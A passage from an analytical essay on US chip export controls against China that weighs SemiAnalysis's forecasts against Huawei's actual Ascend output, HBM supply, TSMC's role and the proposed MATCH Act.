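The good results show that the existing controls weren't ruining anyone. They are much weaker evidence for tighter controls because, as Patel and colleagues say themselves, the main reason for them was China. The Chinese market stayed mostly open during those two boom years, so we can't infer from them what would happen if it closed.

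Some of that boom also came from Chinese companies buying equipment early. In October 2023, Patel and colleagues reported a surge of rush orders placed in expectation of new bans. Lam's revenue from China doubled in one quarter, to $1.67 billion, and China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's revenue. They estimated that four leading toolmakers' combined sales to China had risen from $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $8.7 billion in the third.

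ASML and Lam denied that stockpiling caused the jump, and both predicted lasting demand. ASML said it was filling Chinese orders because other customers had postponed theirs. Lam's figures partly support the denial. Its record quarter was only 4 percent above its previous peak in 2021, so part of the jump was a recovery from a very weak spring. But by 2026 ASML expected only about 20 percent of its revenue to come from China. Demand for AI chips elsewhere would have lowered China's share anyway, but such a steep fall is more consistent with stockpiling than with the steady growth ASML described.

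The industry can reasonably say that its 2023 and 2024 results made its business look stronger than it was, but that is hard to reconcile with what it told investors at the time.

Its complaint about foreign competitors is stronger. If Washington stops Lam from selling a machine that Tokyo Electron also makes, China still gets the machine and an American company loses the sale. Patel and colleagues accept this argument for equipment that is hard to make, such as the very cold etching tools used for advanced flash memory, which only those two companies make. They reject it for equipment that is easier to make, where they expect subsidised Chinese firms such as AMEC to take the business whatever Washington does. They therefore think the United States should not restrict the harder tools on its own if a capable foreign rival exists.

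The argument about research spending is harder to settle, because spending rose while Chinese money was still coming in. One rough guide to the cost of a real closure is JPMorgan's estimate that the tighter controls now before Congress could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, as reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). If China still accounted for a fifth of sales, that would mean losing half the Chinese business. A loss of that size would hurt and might well reduce research spending, but it doesn't look like a death spiral, at least for a company with ASML's hold on its market.

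### What SemiAnalysis wanted instead

Patel and colleagues proposed that the government treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable instead of trying to tell good ones from bad, and assume that imported equipment would serve restricted production until the buyer proved otherwise. They also wanted monthly updates to the Entity List, with checks on who was building next door, and repeated inspections after installation.

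Patel and colleagues' most drastic option was to cut the US-content threshold to zero. Nearly every advanced machine contains some American software, parts or technology, so Washington could then block Dutch and Japanese equipment too. They claimed this could stop Chinese chipmaking from expanding immediately and leave existing fabs badly impaired, or even inoperable, within six months.

They acknowledged that the zero threshold would offend allies, especially the Netherlands, and that China would retaliate severely. Foreign toolmakers would have a reason to design American content out of their machines, although Patel and colleagues thought this practically impossible for years, if only because so much equipment runs on Windows. Suppliers would also lose the operating data that machines in China send back. Patel and colleagues still argued that the zero threshold "must be applied" if AI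 is going to transform society within a decade, but in their closing recommendations they asked only that officials consider it for equipment going to Huawei's network.

SemiAnalysis was willing to accept controls that didn't target older chips, but a rule that treats fabs as interchangeable will also hit factories that really do make chips for cars and washing machines. SemiAnalysis mentions this drawback only briefly, though it makes the rule far broader than the "small yard, high fence" approach of strictly controlling a narrow set of technologies.

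The six-month estimate is also questionable. In October 2023, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would be able to service all of its restricted lithography machines within two years. If they were right, cutting off foreign engineers would do far less damage than the later article suggests.

### What Washington has adopted

BIS addressed several of these complaints in its December 2024 package, issued five weeks after *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. It added several companies to the Entity List, including Pensun and Swaysure, a memory company in Huawei's network. BIS told exporters to treat a physical connection between a customer's fab and an advanced one as a warning sign to resolve before shipping. It also warned them about new customers whose managers overlapped with those of a listed company, a common sign of a shell firm. The new rule on foreign-made equipment also covered American companies'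 factories in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS did not go as far as SemiAnalysis wanted. It still relied on lists and on sellers' diligence, and it left CXMT off the Entity List. It also exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries whose suppliers mattered most, because it expected their governments to write matching rules.

The Netherlands and Japan have only partly matched the US equipment controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors can't. ChinaTalk adds that, as of mid-2026, the Trump administration had not substantially updated the equipment controls.

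A bill introduced in both chambers of Congress in April 2026 closely resembles what SemiAnalysis proposed. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would forbid sales of important equipment to all of China, except to existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. It would separately cut off every facility belonging to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, the memory maker YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong and their affiliates. A wafer bridge would then be pointless, because the buildings at both ends would face the same ban.

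The bill also stops Chinese toolmakers from buying components. It gives allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible 90-day extension. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on any foreign product with "more than zero percent" American content.

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) keeps the distinction between easy and difficult equipment. Officials would restrict a machine only if China can't make a comparable one in sufficient volume, which the Senate text defines as 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries of concern. Immersion DUV machines are on the list regardless, and the U.S. House of Representatives' text explicitly covers them whatever their overlay, which would close the 1980i gap. The House version as introduced would expire after five years.

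The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had by then softened an important provision, which in the original texts required officials to refuse permission for servicing at the named Chinese companies' fabs. Under the compromise, ASML would need American permission, which officials could grant, so the effect would depend on the administration in office. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

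### Would tighter controls work?

Supporters put most of their hopes in the servicing rules. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that ending maintenance and tightening sales of the best DUV machines could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within one year.

ChinaTalk doubts that losing foreign service and parts would shut down China's fabs, though it would hurt them. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could go on repairing the same machines for a new employer at a higher salary. Spare parts are a bigger problem. A DUV machine's laser needs regular replacement, and it is unclear whether Cymer, which ASML owns, or Japan's Gigaphoton could continue to supply new ones. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply them instead.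 The fabs could still shut down if their lithography machines failed, because China has no good substitute for those.

ASML has a different objection, that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The reasoning is that a fab that can't buy from ASML or Lam has to buy Chinese machines, however poor, and its orders pay for the development of better ones.

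Patel and colleagues reply that selling Western equipment to China also speeds up Chinese toolmakers' progress. They write that Chinese fabs often install a domestic machine beside the Western one, run the same experiments on both, and use the Western machine's results to calibrate the domestic one. They add that Beijing would press companies to buy Chinese equipment in any case.

Both effects are probably real, and which is larger depends on the machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition equipment is already at or near the standard that advanced chips require. A ban on foreign versions of that equipment would mostly send customers to Chinese companies that are ready to supply them, so ASML's warning is persuasive there. But Chinese companies don't know how to build the lithography machines that a ban would cut off, and guaranteed orders can't quickly change that. The case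 for stopping sales is therefore strongest for the 1980i and related models, which SemiAnalysis singled out in 2023.

The diplomatic damage that SemiAnalysis predicted has already occurred. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed Dutch opposition to the bill. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and that there was "no leakage" from Europe's own. The American complaint is that Europe's rules still allow ASML to keep China's most advanced fabs running, though he may be right that European companies obey them.

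## Did the controls fail, or did they slow China down?

SemiAnalysis has given three different answers. In September 2023 Patel and colleagues thought it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing. In October 2024 they called the controls effective but leaky. By September 2025 they had concluded that "export controls are working", because Chinese AI laboratories were short of computing power and Huawei was about to run out of memory for its Ascend AI chips.

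In September 2023 Nvidia could still sell the H800 in China, and no rule limited exports of HBM. By the end of 2024 BIS had closed both gaps.

The firm also changed how it judged the controls. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC's reached the market in a Huawei phone in 2023. SemiAnalysis treated that gap of about five years as alarmingly small at the time, but a year later cited it as evidence that the controls had slowed China. In 2025 it paid less attention to whether China could make an advanced chip and more to how many finished AI chips it produced. The number of chips is a better test of a policy meant to limit computing power.

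SemiAnalysis changed its advice much less than its verdict on whether the controls were working. It warned against leaving them as they were both when it thought they were failing and when it thought they were working.

### Ten million chips

In their boldest claim of 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month, which even at 50 percent yield would be enough for over 10 million H100-sized dies a year.

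The arithmetic is correct. They expected the fab to have 15 immersion lithography machines, each exposing 165 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 60 exposures and the machines never stop, the fab can process 29,700 wafers a month, or nearly 360,000 a year. A wafer holds about 60 dies of that size, so the fab would make about 21 million dies a year, half of which would work.

The 50 percent yield is the weak point of the estimate. Yield falls exponentially with die area because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors working would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. At 12 percent, the fab would make about 2.6 million good dies a year. The rumoured defect rate that SemiAnalysis itself reported implies a yield of about 32 percent, or 7 million good dies. Designers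 can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts, so 50 percent wasn't impossible, but good yields on a phone chip were poor evidence for it.

Patel and colleagues later counted 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025. Of these, 653,000 were 910Cs, which contain two dies each, and the rest were 910Bs, which contain one. That makes about 1.46 million dies, most of which SMIC did not make.

SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than the 2023 claim required, so a lack of factory space doesn't explain the shortfall. SMIC gave only a small share of that capacity to Ascends because its yields on large dies were poor and phone processors made better business sense. A shortage of memory mattered less that year. Patel and colleagues estimated that even with enough HBM, Huawei would have made 1.175 million Ascends. Another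 passage in the same article implies nearer 1.5 million, but both figures are far below 10 million.

At a hearing on 19 September, a week after the 2023 article, Representative Darrell Issa raised Huawei's phone with Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. She replied that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the record published by the U.S. House of Representatives. In a letter to BIS that month, however, Republican committee chairs described BIS's rules on Huawei and SMIC as unsuccessful (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).

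Raimondo didn't say what "at scale" meant. Her reassurance was weak for phone processors, because SMIC was already supplying them for a phone that, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*, set off a rally in Huawei's domestic sales. For AI chips, her reassurance held up better than SemiAnalysis's figure of 10 million.

### How the other forecasts turned out

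In 2023 the firm also expected Huawei and SMIC to have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions stayed the same. It described such a process as one with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million, 13 percent short. Huawei's own figure for its 2025 phone chips is 155 million, which would meet that threshold, but Huawei and Epoch AI probably count differently. The forecast was close in either case, and SMIC got that far even though Washington had since tightened the rules. Huawei's Ascend 950, an AI chip that uses the same SMIC process, followed in 2026.

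The forecast for AI chips was less accurate. SemiAnalysis said that Chinese companies would "easily" produce chips as good as Nvidia's A100 on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, in significant volumes, within two years. Huawei did design a chip that good. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that the best version of the 910B was rated at 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 312 trillion for the A100. But the chips Huawei shipped in volume by September 2025 relied mainly on dies from TSMC. Chips made by SMIC met the forecast a few months late, when the Ascend 950 went into mass production in early 2026.

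Huawei's 950 also casts doubt on a related prediction, that SMIC would be able to make large AI dies by 2025. The chip uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used smaller dies because of SMIC's yield.

### TSMC's part in the Ascends

SemiAnalysis was slow to see how much Huawei depended on TSMC, which was not allowed to make chips for Huawei. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and other companies. They called this a huge failure of enforcement, but a small source of chips compared with SMIC.

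Six months later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that TSMC had made the "vast majority" of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo and received 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A wafer holds at most about 80 dies of this size, so the order must have been for at least 36,000 wafers. They called it a common misconception that the 910C was made in China. SemiAnalysis had said much the same about the 910B the previous October.

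The evidence for the new account is good. Patel and colleagues reported that every Ascend 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several more 910Cs, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). These few samples can't establish what share of the dies TSMC made. But the Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted in 2024 and 2025 needed only about two million dies in total, so TSMC could have supplied all of them.

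Asia Times reported that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report of its own investigation. When news of a US inquiry emerged in October 2024, TSMC said it would act promptly on any sign of a problem, according to Fortune (2024).

Huawei's apparent success at making its Ascend AI chips in China depended largely on supplies from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which the controls had failed to stop. The ban on foundry sales had serious gaps, but the limits on SMIC's equipment looked more effective than SemiAnalysis had believed. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues said they believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC.

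### Why memory became the limit

By 2025 the firm expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace TSMC's dies. It thought HBM would be the next shortage. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and China had obtained about 13 million stacks before the restrictions took full effect, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of those stacks directly. BIS announced the HBM rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates. That was enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascends Huawei made the following year. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) says that Washington had been signalling the rule for nine months, so buyers had plenty of warning.

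The rule also covered HBM sold separately but not HBM already packaged with a permitted processor. Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia, Samsung's distributor in the region, was supplying HBM to the Taiwanese design company Faraday, which had it packaged with a cheap processor and sent to China, where buyers could remove the HBM. They pointed to a surge in CoAsia's revenue after the rule took effect, and when revenue later returned to normal, they concluded that the trade had stopped. But revenue can't show what a company sold, and Epoch AI calls its own smuggling estimate from the same kind of data "highly speculative".

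With foreign supplies cut off, Huawei would have to rely on CXMT. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They therefore expected Ascend production to fall by almost two-thirds. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if HBM were plentiful.

CXMT has struggled with HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that it was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will be using nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. They think about 35 percent of its HBM3 memory dies work and 70 percent of the assembled stacks do, for an overall yield of about 25 percent.

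Export controls only partly explain the HBM shortage. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary memory currently earns CXMT more than HBM does and provides over three times as much storage per wafer. Zakaria, in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, argues that CXMT's existing process is good enough for HBM3 and that its assembly problems come mostly from inexperience, since the rules don't restrict the bonding machines. Zakaria expects the lack of EUV lithography to become a serious barrier only around HBM4E, two generations beyond HBM3E. So the shortage clearly shows that cutting off imports hurt Huawei, but it is weaker evidence that the equipment controls did.

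### What Huawei made in 2026

Ascend production did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, and notes that The Wall Street Journal reported the same figure as Huawei's own expectation. Epoch AI divides the total by source of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025
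- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

SemiAnalysis was nearly right about the supply of Chinese HBM, which is enough for 240,000 chips, though each has less memory than a 910C. It was wrong about the other memory supplies. It expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but that year's Ascend chips needed fewer than 6 million of the 13 million stacks. After allowing for other buyers, earlier production and packaging failures, Epoch AI still finds enough left for 280,000 910Cs in 2026. SemiAnalysis had also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in half its chips.

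The number of chips exaggerates the growth, because a 950 is slower than a 910C. Epoch AI puts the 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Converting SemiAnalysis's 2025 chip count the same way gives about 580,000, so computing power rose by about half, whereas SemiAnalysis had predicted a collapse.

Other estimates vary widely:

| Source | AI chips in 2025 | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, via Bloomberg Law | 200,000 or fewer | no estimate |
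| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 without foreign HBM |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| AI Frontiers | no estimate | about 600,000 with Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the bureau's figure in June 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). SemiAnalysis called it "significantly off the mark". Kessler referred to Huawei's "production capacity", so he may have excluded chips built from stockpiled TSMC dies, which would explain much of the difference.

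In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He gives the firm's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000, which looks like its forecast for 2026. The mistake doesn't undermine his conclusion, because even in his high case Huawei made only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

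AI Frontiers covers all Chinese AI chips and assumes 7 million units of Chinese HBM in 2026. It calls these units "dies", but its calculation works only if they are stacks. At eight stacks per chip, and with 70 percent of the finished chips working, 7 million stacks would yield about 610,000 working chips. Seven million stacks is about three and a half times the number SemiAnalysis expected.

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on 2025, but their estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI built its own model, but it used the same estimate of 13 million stockpiled stacks and took CXMT's wafer figures from SemiAnalysis. If those inputs are wrong, both estimates could be wrong.

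### Can Huawei do without fast memory?

Chips without HBM may also be more useful than the firm suggested. The initial training of a model depends mainly on arithmetic speed, so China could do some of it on chips with slower memory, though at a higher cost. Huawei designed its 950PR chip to process long prompts, which also depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

But reasoning models also learn by generating huge numbers of practice answers, which requires fast memory. Huawei's software is another obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei can keep making chips by using slower memory, but those chips can do only part of the work an AI laboratory needs.

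Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. Patel and colleagues calculated that it has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system and 3.6 times the memory, but uses 4.1 times the electricity. They thought China could supply the electricity. The supply of chips is a tighter limit, since all the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis counted in 2025 would fill only 1,700 of these systems.

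### How much did the controls slow China?

Most analysts think the controls have held Huawei back. Epoch AI says they have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete, and estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. McGuire calls Huawei's weakness evidence that the controls are working. CSET judged that they had "almost certainly slowed" the company, because Huawei spent at least two years redesigning the 910 chip for production in China and gained little performance.

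CSET's argument is weaker now than when it was written. CSET assumed that SMIC made the 910B, and suggested that the chip had fewer working cores than its predecessor because of low yields or scarce capacity at SMIC. If TSMC made most of the dies, SMIC's limits can explain the chip's design but not how many Huawei sold.

Comparisons with Nvidia can also mislead, because Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia even without controls. The best evidence that the controls had an effect is what Huawei did to get round them. It bought dies through an intermediary, stockpiled memory and put slower memory in half its 2026 chips. A company with free access to TSMC and Samsung would have had little reason to do any of this. The controls plainly slowed Huawei down and reduced its output. But SemiAnalysis's estimate of the lost output, the difference between 5 million chips and 300,000, was much too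 large for 2026, because Huawei found memory for over a million more chips than SemiAnalysis expected.

Officials have been reluctant to say the controls have succeeded. When Kessler gave his low estimate in 2025, he warned against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly. He sounded more confident in July 2026, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Members of both parties pressed him at that hearing about gaps in enforcement and the stalled Entity List, according to Legis1, and he described the enforcement unit as overburdened.
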